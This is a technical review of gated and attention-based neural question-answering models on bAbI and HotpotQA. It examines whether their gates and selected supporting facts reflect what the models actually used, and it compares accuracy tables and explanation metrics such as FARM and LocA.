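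The dynamic memory network's gates are trained to select one sentence per pass. On the football story, the target would be sentence 1 on the first pass and sentence 3 on the second, so an open gate on sentence 3 during the first pass would count as an error even though sentence 3 is a supporting fact. In Raiman and Sidor's single reading, the gates on both sentences should be open. The dynamic memory network therefore learns which facts to use and in what order.

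Kumar and colleagues also tried replacing the gated GRU with a weighted average of the sentence vectors. The weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates the gate scores and divides each result by their total. If the scores are 3, −1 and 0, the sigmoid gives gates of 0.95, 0.27 and 0.50, while the softmax gives weights of 0.94, 0.02 and 0.05. The softmax version achieved better results. They suggest this is probably because it encourages sparsity and suits choosing a single sentence. But its weights must sum to 1, so they are attention weights. The same scores look much more selective after a softmax than after a sigmoid, which matters when comparing pictures from the two versions.

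### Gating an input and gating an update

A gate of 0 on the update leaves the state unchanged, but with a gate of 0 on the input, the LSTM can still change its memory. The LSTM's new content and its own gates also depend on the previous state and a bias, which Raiman and Sidor's gate does not scale. Suppose one entry of the memory is 1 and, with a blank input, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new content is 0.4. The entry becomes 0.9·1 + 0.5·0.4 = 1.1. If the forget gate stays at 0.9 and the LSTM adds no new content, 13 blank inputs in a row shrink the entry from 1 to about 0.25. The network can learn weights that hold the memory steady through blank inputs, but the gate doesn't guarantee this.

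Gates on the update preserve most of the state even when they are slightly open. After 13 gates of 0.01 in a row, about 88% of the old state would remain.

An input gate at 0 blocks a sentence's content, but the network still takes a step for that sentence. An LSTM could learn to count these blank steps, so its answer could depend on the number of irrelevant sentences. An update gate at 0 leaves the state unchanged, as if the network had skipped the sentence's vector. In the dynamic memory network, though, the vectors of later sentences may still carry some of the earlier sentence's content.

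### Learning to select from answers alone

Weston and colleagues described supporting-fact labels as far stronger supervision than is typically realistic. Later models for bAbI did not use them. According to *Working Memory Networks* (2018), end-to-end memory networks replaced the hard selection of a sentence with soft attention, so errors in the answers could also train the selection.

In *Dynamic Memory Networks for Visual and Textual Question Answering*, Xiong, Merity and Socher (2016) adapted the dynamic memory network to train without labelled supporting facts and called the result DMN+. They suspected that the original had done poorly without labels because each sentence vector carried information only from earlier sentences, and because related sentences could be many words apart. DMN+ encodes each sentence separately, then runs a GRU over the sentence vectors in both directions, so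 each final vector contains information from the sentences before and after it.

DMN+ computes its gates from only four of the features, the two products and the two absolute differences, and applies a softmax across the sentences. A plain weighted average would lose the order of the sentences, so Xiong and colleagues put the resulting weight inside a GRU. An ordinary GRU mixes old and new content using its own update gate u:

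GRU(cₜ, hₜ₋₁) = u ⊙ h̃ₜ + (1 − u) ⊙ hₜ₋₁

Here h̃ₜ is the new content. In Kumar and colleagues' update, the sentence gate g multiplies the effect of u, so the share of new content is g·u. If g is 0.9 and u is 0.1, new content makes up only 9% of the state, even though the sentence gate looks open. DMN+ replaces u with g:

hₜ = gₜ·h̃ₜ + (1 − gₜ)·hₜ₋₁

A weight of 0.9 now means 90% new content. But the weights used as gates are attention weights from a softmax, so they sum to 1 across sentences, and two sentences cannot both have a weight of 0.9 on the same pass.

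### Query-reduction networks

In *Query-Reduction Networks for Question Answering*, Seo, Min and colleagues (2016) went back to a separate sigmoid gate for each sentence, again without labels. Their gate zₜ depends on the elementwise product of the sentence and the current query, and controls an update of the same form as in DMN+. The new content h̃ₜ depends only on the sentence and the query, not on the previous state.

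Stacked layers replace repeated passes. The first layer's state at each sentence becomes the second layer's query at that sentence. On the football story, the first layer can turn "Where is the football?" into something like "Where is John?" at sentence 1 and keep it until sentence 3, where the second layer finds the answer, the garden. Seo and colleagues trained a decoder to put these intermediate queries into words, and on a similar story about an apple it produced "Where is Sandra?". The first layer reads the story both forwards and backwards, so a query can reflect later sentences.

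Because the new content doesn't depend on the previous state, we can calculate exactly how much each sentence contributes to a layer's final state. Sentence i's share is its own gate multiplied by (1 − z) for every later sentence. With gates of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 on the football story, the shares are 0.14, 0.04 and 0.80. Sentence 1 has the highest gate value, but the update at sentence 3 overwrites most of sentence 1's contribution.

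Because of this overwriting, training on answers can also close gates without supporting-fact labels or a sparsity penalty. If 13 irrelevant sentences follow an important one in the same layer and each has a gate of 0.2, only about 5% of the important sentence's contribution remains at the end. When the answer depends on that contribution, training lowers the 13 gates.

In one extension, Seo and colleagues add a reset gate r, which makes an open update gate z harder to interpret. The reset gate multiplies only the new content, so the update becomes z·r·h̃ₜ + (1 − z)·hₜ₋₁. When Sandra drops the apple in one of their stories, the update gate is 0.83 and the forward reset gate is 0.05. The layer keeps 17% of its old state and adds only 4% of the new content, so the open update gate mainly erases the old state.

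### Recurrent entity networks

Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, divided the memory into slots, between 5 and 20 in most cases, each with its own gate. Ideally, each slot follows one person or object. Slot j has a learned key wⱼ, which stays fixed while the network reads, and a content vector hⱼ, which changes. For a sentence vector s, the gate and the update are:

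gⱼ = σ(s·hⱼ + s·wⱼ)

hⱼ ← hⱼ + gⱼ·h̃ⱼ, which the network then rescales to length 1

The slot loses old content through rescaling. For example, if a slot contains (1, 0) and the network adds (0, 1), rescaling gives about (0.71, 0.71), so the old content shrinks from 1 to 0.71. If the gate is 0, the slot doesn't change.

Henaff and colleagues describe how they want such gates to behave on a story like the football one. "John picked up the football" should open the slots for John and the football, because the sentence matches their keys. "John went to the garden" should open John's slot again, and also the football's, because that slot's content now includes John. The network can then update the football's location in a single pass through the story.

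The network does all this before it receives the question. "Mary went to the kitchen" should therefore open Mary's slot, since the question might be about her. Even if every gate works as intended, the open gates show only which sentences changed which slots. The network selects among the slots later, using a softmax that weights them by how well they match the question.

Madotto and Attardi (2017), in *Question Dependent Recurrent Entity Network for Question Answering*, trained without supporting-fact labels and gave the gates access to the question by adding a term s·q to the score. This term is the same for every slot, so it can open all the gates wider for a given sentence but cannot favour the football's slot over Mary's. It may also fail to favour the right sentences. "John went to the garden" doesn't mention the football, and if its vector matches the question because both concern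 places, "Mary went to the kitchen" will probably match too.

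## What happened to accuracy on bAbI, and did the gates open on the supporting facts?

Raiman and Sidor used 1,000 examples for each bAbI task. They trained their two-level gated LSTM on 800 and used the other 200 for validation, stopping when the validation score stopped rising. They trained four versions: with only the word penalty, with only the fact labels, with both, and with neither. They compared these with Weston and colleagues' results for a plain LSTM and for a memory network that learned from the supporting-fact labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on seven of the tasks and the average over all 20.

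| Task | Plain LSTM | Memory network | Gates only | Word penalty | Fact labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single supporting fact | 50 | 100 | 81 | 45 | 100 | 99 |
| Two supporting facts | 20 | 100 | 32 | 19 | 30 | 32 |
| Three supporting facts | 20 | 100 | 19 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Three-argument relations | 70 | 98 | 51 | 66 | 40 | 31 |
| Conjunction | 74 | 100 | 75 | 66 | 99 | 99 |
| Size reasoning | 52 | 95 | 54 | 90 | 89 | 50 |
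| Agents' motivations | 91 | 100 | 95 | 63 | 66 | 96 |
| Mean of all 20 tasks | 49.2 | 93.4 | 56.4 | 52.1 | 57.5 | 58.0 |

### Penalties and labels

The word penalty and the labels made little difference to mean accuracy. The penalty lowered it by about 4 points, the labels raised it by 1, and the two together raised it by less than 2. The best version still scored 35 points below the memory network, which had the same labels. It reached the 95% pass mark on three tasks, compared with 16 for the memory network.

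Even without a penalty or labels, the gated network's average accuracy was 7 points higher than the plain LSTM's. This doesn't show that the gates helped, because the gated network also has separate levels for words and facts and a stack of six LSTMs at the upper level. The comparison doesn't include a two-level network without gates.

The word penalty alone helped on 7 tasks, made no difference on 2 and hurt on 11. On the single-fact task, it cut accuracy from 81% to 45%, below the plain LSTM. Raiman and Sidor highlight a 14% gain on three-argument relations, and note that this task has longer sentences, so the word gates have more words to filter. But the plain LSTM was still more accurate on that task, and adding the fact labels to the penalty lowered the gated network's accuracy to 31%.

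They also varied the weights of the penalty and the labels on one task, basic induction. With weak word penalties, accuracy was mostly in the 40s. With the strongest, it was between 23% and 25% regardless of the label weight, close to the plain LSTM's 23%. We would expect this if the penalty had closed nearly all the word gates and left the network to guess.

A badly chosen penalty could therefore explain some of the drops in accuracy in the table. Raiman and Sidor don't state which value of λ produced each result, but trying values close to 0 should have produced a network about as accurate as the one without a penalty. The drop from 95% to 63% on agents' motivations suggests that the search was too coarse or that training was unstable.

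The labels raised accuracy from 81% to 100% on the single-fact task and from 75% to 99% on conjunction, but they did not improve it on questions that need two or three facts. Labeling the sentences the gates should select was not enough for this network to answer from several sentences at once.

### The claim about 17 tasks

Raiman and Sidor state that the network without penalties did worse than the networks with penalties on 17 of the 20 tasks. They count the fact labels as a penalty too. The word penalty improved results on 7 tasks, the labels on 8, and the combination on 11. Reaching 17 requires picking the best of these three versions separately for each task, which gives 15 wins, 2 ties and 3 losses, and then counting the ties as wins.

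This way of counting favours the penalties even if they have no effect. If the four scores on each task differed only by luck, each version would be equally likely to come first, so one of the three penalised versions would come first on 15 of the 20 tasks on average. That is the number of wins in the table. The claim that the combination gave the best results on 7 tasks also depends on ties. It was the outright best of the four versions on 4 tasks.

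Eight of the 15 wins are by 3 points or less. With 1,000 test questions and accuracy around 50%, two equally good networks would often differ by 2 points because of which questions were in the test. Some of the other wins are much larger, but luck in training can also produce large differences. On size reasoning, the penalty and the labels each raised accuracy by about 35 points, but using both lowered it by 4. That pattern is hard to explain if either one consistently helps.

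Other researchers found that training on bAbI was erratic. *End-To-End Memory Networks* reports that the same model sometimes failed badly, depending on its random starting weights. Its remedy was to train the model 10 times and keep the run with the lowest training error. Xiong and colleagues also trained 10 times and kept the run with the lowest validation loss, and Henaff and colleagues made 10 runs per task because of high variance. On the basic induction task, the end-to-end memory network's error fell from 52.1% to 1.6% when the softmaxes were left out at the start of training and added later.

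Raiman and Sidor report no error bars or repeated runs, so a 35-point gap on a single task could come from one lucky run. Their results may look worse than those of later papers partly because those papers kept the best of several attempts.

### Reading the story more than once

The dynamic memory network, which also learned from supporting-fact labels, did far better. Kumar and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 93.6%, with 98.2% on two supporting facts, where the gated LSTM with labels got 30% to 32%. The dynamic memory network scored higher than the memory network on counting (96.9% versus 85%) but slightly lower on two and three supporting facts, which they attribute to the difficulty of encoding long stories with a recurrent network.

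The two gated networks differ in many ways. For example, the dynamic memory network started from word vectors trained on other text and learned to select sentences before it learned to answer. But Kumar and colleagues also varied the maximum number of passes and kept the rest of the design the same. Accuracy on the task with three supporting facts was 0% with one pass and 95.2% with five. Accuracy on the counting task rose from 48.8% to 96.9%.

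Two networks trained without supporting-fact labels show a similar effect. *End-To-End Memory Networks* compares one, two and three passes. *Query-Regression Networks for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Farhadi and Hajishirzi, 2016), which first presented the query-reduction network, compares different numbers of layers, since layers serve as passes in that design. The table converts the papers' error rates to accuracy. All the networks had 1,000 training examples per task.

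| Task and network | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, end-to-end memory network | 38.0 | 84.4 | 86.0 | – |
| Two facts, query-reduction network | 34.3 | 99.3 | 99.5 | – |
| Three facts, end-to-end memory network | 23.1 | 68.4 | 66.9 | – |
| Three facts, query-reduction network | 31.8 | 94.3 | 98.8 | – |
| Three facts, dynamic memory network | 0 | 16.7 | 64.7 | 95.2 |

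One reason for the improvement is the problem described earlier: a network reading in order has to let facts through in case they matter later. In three-fact stories, this can happen even when the network already knows who has the football:

1. Mary got the football.
2. Mary journeyed to the office.
3. Mary journeyed to the bathroom.

The question is "Where was the football before the bathroom?" and the answer is "office". When the network reaches sentence 2, it has no information about whether the bathroom will be Mary's next stop. If she went to the garden in between, the answer would be "garden" and the office would be irrelevant. On a second pass, the network can already have Mary's trip to the bathroom in memory and use it to identify the move just before.

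A network can also use information from later sentences by reading the story backwards. In one example from Seo and colleagues, the story begins with "Mice are afraid of wolves" and continues with "Gertrude is a mouse", and the question is "What is Gertrude afraid of?" In the two-layer network, the first layer's gate was 0.77 on the sentence about Gertrude, and the second layer's gate was 0.78 on the earlier sentence about mice. The first layer reads in both directions, so it can turn the question into one about mice and carry it back to the start of the story. The two-layer network answered every question in this task correctly, while the one-layer network, which reads only forwards, answered 60.6% correctly. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of adding a second layer from the effect of reading backwards.

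The dynamic memory network's results have another explanation. The network is trained to select one sentence per pass, so with one pass it can't select three facts, whatever their order. Its score of 0% is also lower than the roughly 17% it would get by guessing among six places, which suggests that the limit on passes did more than deprive it of information. Kumar and colleagues do not explain the low score.

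A network can sometimes answer accurately after reading the story only once. The recurrent entity network of Henaff and colleagues reads the story once, before it sees the question. With 10,000 training examples per task, it answered 99.9% of two-fact questions and 95.9% of three-fact questions correctly, because it is designed to track every person and object in the story. A single reading therefore limits how selective the gates can be more than it limits what the network can answer.

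More passes can also lower accuracy. With six layers and 1,000 examples, the query-reduction network's accuracy on questions with three supporting facts fell to 84.7%. In sentiment analysis, Kumar and colleagues got 52.1% with two passes and 50.1% with three, and they report overfitting.

### Accuracy without the labels

The original dynamic memory network was much less accurate without the labels. Trained with them on 1,000 examples per task, it scored 98.2% on two facts and 95.2% on three. When Xiong and colleagues trained it without them, it scored 64.0% and 57.8%, even with 10,000 examples per task.

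The improved version, DMN+, reached 99.7% accuracy on questions that need two supporting facts and 98.9% on those that need three, without labels for the supporting facts. On two-fact questions, the new sentence encoding alone reduced the error from 36.0% to 0.1%, before any change to the gates. On three-fact questions, the new encoding reduced the error from 42.2% to 19.0%, putting the sentence gate inside the GRU reduced it to 9.2%, and a new memory update with separate weights for each pass reduced it to 1.1%.

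The next table compares mean accuracy over the 20 tasks. A dash means that the papers discussed here give no figure.

| Network | Fact labels in training | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated LSTM, penalty and labels | yes | 58.0 | – |
| Memory network | yes | 93.4 | 96.8 |
| Dynamic memory network | yes | 93.6 | – |
| Dynamic memory network | no | – | 88.2 |
| DMN+ | no | 66.8 | 97.2 |
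| End-to-end memory network | no | 87.6 | 95.8 |
| The same with gates between passes | no | 87.3 | 96.3 |
| Query-reduction network | no | 90.1 | 99.7 |
| Recurrent entity network | no | 70.4 | 99.5 |
| Entity network with question in the gate | no | 81.4 | – |

The two best networks with 1,000 examples both used labels, but with 10,000 examples several networks without labels did better than the labelled memory network. The figure for DMN+ with 1,000 examples comes from another programmer's code, which Seo and colleagues used because the original code was not public.

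The gates in *Gated End-to-End Memory Networks* (2016) control what passes from one reading to the next and do not select sentences. They barely changed mean accuracy on bAbI compared with the best version of the ungated network.

Madotto and Attardi added the question to the entity network's gates, which raised mean accuracy by 11 points. On the task with two supporting facts, however, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 32.4%. The drop fits the weakness described earlier, that the question doesn't help their gate with a sentence that names only the person carrying the football.

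The networks trained without labels marking which sentences to select are useful for studying selection. If their gates still open on the supporting facts, they must have learned this from learning to answer the questions.

### The story in *Occam's Gates*

Raiman and Sidor do not report how often their gates agreed with the labels. They show one story from bAbI's single-fact task at three points in training. Darker text means a more open fact gate, and yellow highlighting marks the open word gates.

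At 20% validation accuracy, the gates did not separate the important sentences from the rest. At 60%, the fact gates highlighted the relevant sentences, but the word gates still followed no convincing pattern. At 100%, the fact gates opened on the person in the question and the word gates on words about location. From this, Raiman and Sidor suggest that an LSTM without gates can also find the right person and place, but that gates help it ignore facts about other people.

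The match in the final picture is expected, because the fact loss pushes the gates towards the labels. It shows that the network could learn to select the right sentence in this story. The word gates are more interesting because they had no labels and learned only from the answer, the facts and the penalty. But one story can't show how often they picked out the location.

A sentence can mention the person in the question without being the supporting fact. If John goes to the kitchen and later to the garden, only the garden sentence supports the answer to "Where is John?" A gate that opens on every sentence about John would look sensible but would also select the outdated kitchen sentence.

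A picture from the two-fact task would be more informative, because the labelled network got only 30% of the answers right there. If its gates opened on both supporting facts, the errors came from how the LSTM combined them, but if the gates missed one, the errors came at least partly from the selection. An agreement score for this task could have distinguished the two explanations.

### Gates and weights on the wrong sentences

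The other papers also rely mainly on examples, but several give the numbers. *End-To-End Memory Networks* shows the attention weights for each pass beside the supporting-fact labels, which the network did not have in training. For "Where is the milk?", the first two passes put weights of 0.88 and 1.00 on the sentence in which John took the milk, and the third put 1.00 on the sentence in which he moved to the hallway. Both sentences are supporting facts, and "hallway" is the answer.

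For "Where is John?", the first pass gave a weight of 0.60 to the sentence about John's latest move, to the bathroom, and 0.37 to an outdated sentence about his move to the bedroom. In the second pass, the outdated sentence's weight fell to 0.02. A reader who saw only the first pass would conclude that the bedroom sentence mattered a lot.

In a third example, about the sizes of boxes and suitcases, the first-pass weights on the printed sentences add up to only 0.21. Attention weights must sum to 1, so most of the weight was on something the figure doesn't show. The caption still states that the model learned to focus on the correct supporting sentences.

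Seo and colleagues print the gates of both layers for several stories. The table shows their three-fact example, where the question is "Where was the football before the bathroom?" and the network correctly answers "office". The last column gives each sentence's share of the second layer's final state, calculated with the formula from the previous section. This calculation assumes that the five sentences shown are consecutive and end the story.

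| Sentence | Layer 1 gate | Layer 2 gate | Share of final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary got the football there. | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| John went back to the bedroom. | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Mary journeyed to the office. | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Mary journeyed to the bathroom. | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mary dropped the football. | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The highest gate in each layer is on a sentence needed to answer the question. But the second layer also has a gate of 0.57 on John's move to the bedroom, which has nothing to do with the football. If we count a sentence as selected when its gate in either layer is above 0.5, the network selected two unnecessary sentences and two of the three necessary ones. It did not select Mary's move to the bathroom.

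The error on John's move looks less serious given the last column. The gate is 0.88 at the next sentence, so that update overwrites most of what the network stored about John, and his sentence makes up only 6% of the final state. The first sentence makes up almost none of that state, but it can still affect the answer through the query that the first layer passes to the second.

An open gate can lose its effect in the same way in the first layer. In a two-fact story, Sandra picks up an apple and drops it, and then Daniel picks it up and goes to the hallway. The first-layer gate was 0.95 when Sandra picked up the apple and 0.88 when Daniel did, so ranking the two sentences by gate alone would wrongly put Sandra's first. The second layer finds the answer at the sentence where Daniel goes to the hallway. By then, again assuming no sentences are missing between the printed ones, Sandra's sentence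 accounts for about 2% of the first layer's forward state and Daniel's for about 80%.

The two layers can also suggest opposite conclusions. For "How many objects is Sandra carrying?", the second layer's gates were 0.89 and 0.97 on the sentences in which Sandra picks up and discards an apple. The first layer's gates on those sentences were 0.02 and 0.26, and were most open on Mary's moves (0.67 and 0.91) and Daniel's (0.70). Seo and colleagues describe the model as focusing on facts about Sandra, which is true only of the second layer. Choosing the layer after seeing which one fits makes a match much easier to find.

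Entity networks are harder to interpret because every sentence has a separate gate for each memory slot. Madotto and Attardi show heat maps for one single-fact story with the question "Where is Mary?" In the original entity network, one slot's gate opened on sentences about Sandra, and others opened on sentences about John, Daniel and Mary. The gates followed the people in the story instead of selecting the facts needed to answer the question, as we would expect when the network processes the story before it receives the question.

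In their own version, the gates opened only on sentences about Mary, but all 20 slots opened together. They suggest that a sparser pattern would be better. They also tried to visualize other tasks but found the pictures hard to understand because the stories had too many sentences. The gates were readable only on one of the simplest tasks, where it is clearest which sentence matters.

Xiong and colleagues trained DMN+ on bAbI but show its gates only on photographs. Kumar and colleagues took their sentiment examples from sentences that the network got right with two passes and wrong with one. In one, the first pass concentrates on "best", and the second shifts towards "lukewarm" once the context has made clear that "best" is not praise. These examples illustrate how a second pass can help, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because they were chosen from cases where it did.

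### Measuring the match

The bAbI labels make it possible to measure selection over a whole test set. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) uses them to study attention in language models on stories padded with unrelated text. It defines recall as the fraction of the supporting text that a selection keeps, and mass as the total attention weight on that text. A similar measure for soft gates would divide the sum of the gates on supporting facts by the sum of all the gates. For gates of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 on the football story, it would be (0.9 + 0.8)/1.9, or about 0.89.

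*Structured Attention Networks* (2017) reports answer accuracy and supporting-fact selection accuracy for three attention models on bAbI, with 1,000 examples per task. On the two-fact task, one model answered 87.3% of the questions correctly but had a selection accuracy of only 46.8%. Another answered 84.7% correctly and had a selection accuracy of 81.8%. Models with similar answer accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well their selections match the labels.

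On the task with three supporting facts, the model with the highest answer accuracy got 52.6% of the questions right, but its selection accuracy was only 1.4%. Selection presumably counts as correct only when the model picks all three facts, since random picks from a story of 25 sentences would include one of them more than 1.4% of the time. If so, the model answered at least 51% of the questions correctly without selecting all three facts.

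## Does agreement with the supporting facts show that the model used them?

If the gates were trained on supporting-fact labels, their agreement with those labels is poor evidence that the model used the selected sentences. The first stage of training a dynamic memory network, for example, uses only the gate loss. At the end of that stage, the gates could match every label while the part that produces answers still had its random starting weights, so the answers would be guesses.

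The second stage adds the answer loss, but a network can lower the two losses separately. The network that names the last place in the football story would do this. Gates that also match the labels on new stories have learned to recognise supporting facts, but the rest of the network may still ignore some of those facts.

Agreement with the supporting facts is better evidence when the network was trained only on answers, without labels for those facts, because training then favours selecting them only if that helps the model answer. In *HOP, UNION, GENERATE*, Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023) trained a model this way to choose sets of sentences for multi-step questions. They report that it selected supporting facts more accurately than earlier methods trained without these labels, and answered about as accurately.

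Agreement between the gates and the labeled supporting facts doesn't prove that the model used those facts. Supporting facts often share words with the question, so a gate that has learned to open on shared words will match many labels, even in stories where the labeled sentence makes no difference to the answer. Comparing the gates with a rule that selects sentences by word overlap would show how much of the agreement word overlap explains.

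### HotpotQA

The supporting facts in bAbI come from a simulation, whereas people marked the ones in HotpotQA, a dataset of about 113,000 questions. To build it, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers paragraphs from two Wikipedia articles and asked them to write a question that required both, then mark the sentences that determine the answer. One question is "What is the area of the desert that Ghanzi is in the middle of?" One supporting fact is that Ghanzi, a town in Botswana, is in the Kalahari Desert, and the other is that the desert covers 900,000 km². In the version discussed here, the model receives the two paragraphs containing these facts mixed with eight others found by a search based on the question.

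Researchers score both the answer and the selected sentences by F1, which combines precision and recall. For the sentences, precision is the share of selected sentences that are labelled, and recall is the share of labelled sentences that the model selected. For the answer, F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer. The labels are less certain than those in bAbI. When Yang and colleagues compared the original workers' responses with the closest response from at least three other workers, both the answer and the marked sentences matched exactly on only 52.3% of questions.

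Yang and colleagues' own model has no gate on sentences. A small classifier predicts which sentences are supporting facts, and another part predicts the answer. The two share their lower layers, so training on the supporting-fact labels can affect the answers. After training, though, deleting the classifier would leave every answer unchanged. Yang and colleagues nonetheless propose comparing the classifier's choices with the labels to test how explainable the model is.

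Training with the supporting-fact labels as a side task raised the model's answer F1 from 56.2 to 58.3. When the model received only the supporting facts as its text, it scored 67.0. The side task therefore produced only about 2 of the roughly 11 points gained by giving the model just the right sentences.

### Silent and unused facts

In *F1 is Not Enough!*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) examined the outputs of this model and an improved 2019 version, and found two kinds of mismatch between the sentences a model reports and those it uses. A silent fact is a sentence that the model uses but does not report. An unused fact is a sentence that the model reports although it has no relation to the predicted answer.

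Both occur in the Ghanzi example. The model correctly answered 900,000 km², but it did not report the sentence that contains this figure. It reported the sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi, so a user who saw only these sentences could not check the answer. The answer F1 is 1. The fact F1 is 0.5, because one of the two reported sentences is correct and one of the two labelled sentences is missing.

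The evidence for the silent fact is fairly good, because the model answers by marking where a span of text starts and ends. The evidence for unused facts is weaker, because Schuff and colleagues identified them by reading, and a sentence that looks irrelevant to a reader may still have affected the model.

F1 also gives some good explanations low scores. An explanation that identifies exactly the sentence that caused a wrong answer can score 0, as with the answer "kitchen" in the football story.

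### Selecting facts and forgetting the rest

To prevent silent facts, Schuff and colleagues changed the 2019 model so that its answer depends on its selection. Their select-and-forget model uses recurrent and self-attention layers to compute two sets of vectors for the text. It uses the first set to predict which sentences are supporting facts, then replaces the vectors of all other sentences in the second set with zeros. This selection step is a hard gate trained on labels. The model then predicts the answer from the question and the remaining vectors.

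On the Ghanzi question, this model could no longer use the vectors of the sentence containing 900,000 km² to mark that figure as the answer unless it had selected the sentence. However, the model can still select facts it doesn't use, because the answering part can ignore any sentence it receives and the supporting-fact labels still train the selection.

The second change adds a coupling term to the training loss of the original model:

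J_reg = pₐ·(1 − pₑ)·c₁ + (1 − pₐ)·[pₑ·c₂ + (1 − pₑ)·c₃]

Here pₐ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and pₑ measures how strongly it selects the labelled facts. The constants are the costs of three outcomes: a correct answer with other facts (c₁), a wrong answer with the labelled facts (c₂), and a wrong answer with other facts (c₃). A correct answer with the labelled facts costs nothing. With the constants chosen for the original model, 4.96, 2.02 and 3.10, and with pₐ = 0.8 and pₑ = 0.5, the term is:

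0.8·0.5·4.96 + 0.2·(0.5·2.02 + 0.5·3.10) ≈ 2.50

Schuff and colleagues introduced the term because the usual loss rewards selecting the labelled facts even when they don't explain the model's answer. The term discourages this only if c₂ is larger than c₃. Their random search chose a c₂ smaller than c₃, so the term rewards selecting the labelled facts even when the answer is wrong. It also doesn't penalize selecting extra sentences, since pₑ covers only the labelled ones. Recall rose from 85.3% to 93.3% and precision fell from 78.0% to 66.8%, as we would expect from a model that selects more sentences.

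### Two scores that don't need labels

FARM, the fact-removal score, tests the selection by deleting sentences and running the model again. Let c_rel be the share of answers that change after deleting up to k of the selected sentences, starting with those the model rated most relevant. Let c_irr be the share that change after deleting up to k of the others. Then:

FARM(k) = c_rel / (1 + c_irr)

With k = 4, deleting selected sentences changed 77.06% of the original model's answers, and deleting other sentences changed 16.39%. The model's FARM score is therefore 0.7706/(1 + 0.1639) ≈ 0.662.

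LocA, the answer-location score, measures whether the answer lies in a selected sentence. If I is the number of answers inside the selection, O the number outside it and A the total, then LocA = I/(A + O). For the original model, 67.48% of answers were inside and 11.55% outside, so LocA is 0.6748/1.1155 ≈ 0.605. The shares don't add up to 100%, partly because some answers come from article titles, which never count as facts.

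The table gives the results on HotpotQA in percent.

| Model | Answer F1 | Fact F1 | Changed, selected removed | Changed, others removed | FARM(4) | LocA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8 | 79.3 | 77.1 | 16.4 | 66.2 | 60.5 |
| Select and forget | 60.0 | 80.1 | 86.1 | 13.9 | 75.5 | 70.6 |
| Coupling term | 63.6 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 11.4 | 73.3 | 67.9 |
| Both changes | 60.6 | 77.5 | 84.6 | 10.4 | 76.6 | 75.6 |

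Making the answer depend on the selection lowered answer F1 by almost 4 points and raised FARM by 9, while agreement with the labels rose by less than 1. Judged by agreement alone, the two models would have looked nearly the same. With the coupling term, agreement fell and FARM rose. On the joint F1 for answers and facts that HotpotQA's leaderboard uses to rank models, the original model came first, at 52.5, and the model with both changes came last, at 49.0. Their positions were reversed on FARM and LocA.

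FARM is closer to a test of reliance than F1 is, because it measures whether the answer changes when the input is changed. But these models usually copy their answer from the text, so deleting the sentence that contains it forces a new answer unless the same words occur elsewhere. A selection can therefore get a high FARM score because it includes that sentence, even if the other selected sentences contributed nothing.

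The network that names the last place in the football story would get a perfect FARM(4) score even though it never uses sentence 1. Deleting sentences 1 and 3 changes its answer to "kitchen", and deleting sentence 2 changes nothing, so the score is 1/(1 + 0) = 1. FARM(1) deletes only the top-rated sentence, so it could detect this only if the network rated sentence 1 above sentence 3.

The formula can also give the same score to models with different failings. A model would score 0.5 if its answer changed after every deletion, or if its answers changed in half the cases when selected sentences were deleted and never when unselected ones were. The two components are therefore more informative than the score. For the select-and-forget model, deleting unselected sentences changed 13.9% of answers. The deletions may have altered its selection, or the vectors it kept may have carried information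 from other sentences.

The same doubt arises because the select-and-forget model sometimes answered correctly without selecting any of the labelled facts, the sentences that people marked as necessary. When it selected none of them, it still gave exactly the right answer 20.6% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the original model. Such cases made up only about 2% of predictions.

### Questions that don't need both facts

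A sentence can be labeled a supporting fact even if it isn't needed to answer the question. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that reads each of HotpotQA's ten paragraphs separately and takes its answer from the most promising one. The model can't combine two paragraphs, but it reached an answer F1 of 67.1, close to the 69.8 of the best model in their comparison.

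One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve was established to protect. One paragraph says that the reserve protects bonobos, and another says that people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a model can find the name without using the information about the reserve. If the model also reported the sentence about the reserve as a supporting fact, its report would match the labels even though it hadn't needed that sentence to answer.

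People can also often answer linked questions without one of the two paragraphs each question was written for. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 on 200 linked questions with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1 with one of those two paragraphs missing. Min and colleagues examined 100 such questions and judged that only 27 required both steps. Another 35 were easy because the distracting paragraphs contained no other answer of the right type, and 26 contained more information than was needed to identify the answer. Yang and colleagues had estimated that one of the two paragraphs was enough for about 6% of questions. The estimates differ at least partly because Min and colleagues took into account what a reader can rule out from the other eight paragraphs.

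Even when a shortcut exists, a given model may not take it. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested whether models do by adding decoy paragraphs. One question asks what title a football federation voted to give the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel in 1992. The answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", is in a paragraph about his father, Peter, and a model can find it by looking for the words about the vote. The decoy is a similar paragraph about someone else, who was voted "World's Best Defender". The correct answer stays the same, but a model now has to work out who Kasper's father is.

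The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly. The one-step model is similar to that of Yang and colleagues, and the two-step model focuses on different parts of the question at each step.

| Model | Ordinary test | Decoys added | Decoys added, trained with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| One-step with fact labels | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
| Two-step | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
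| Two-step with fact labels | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

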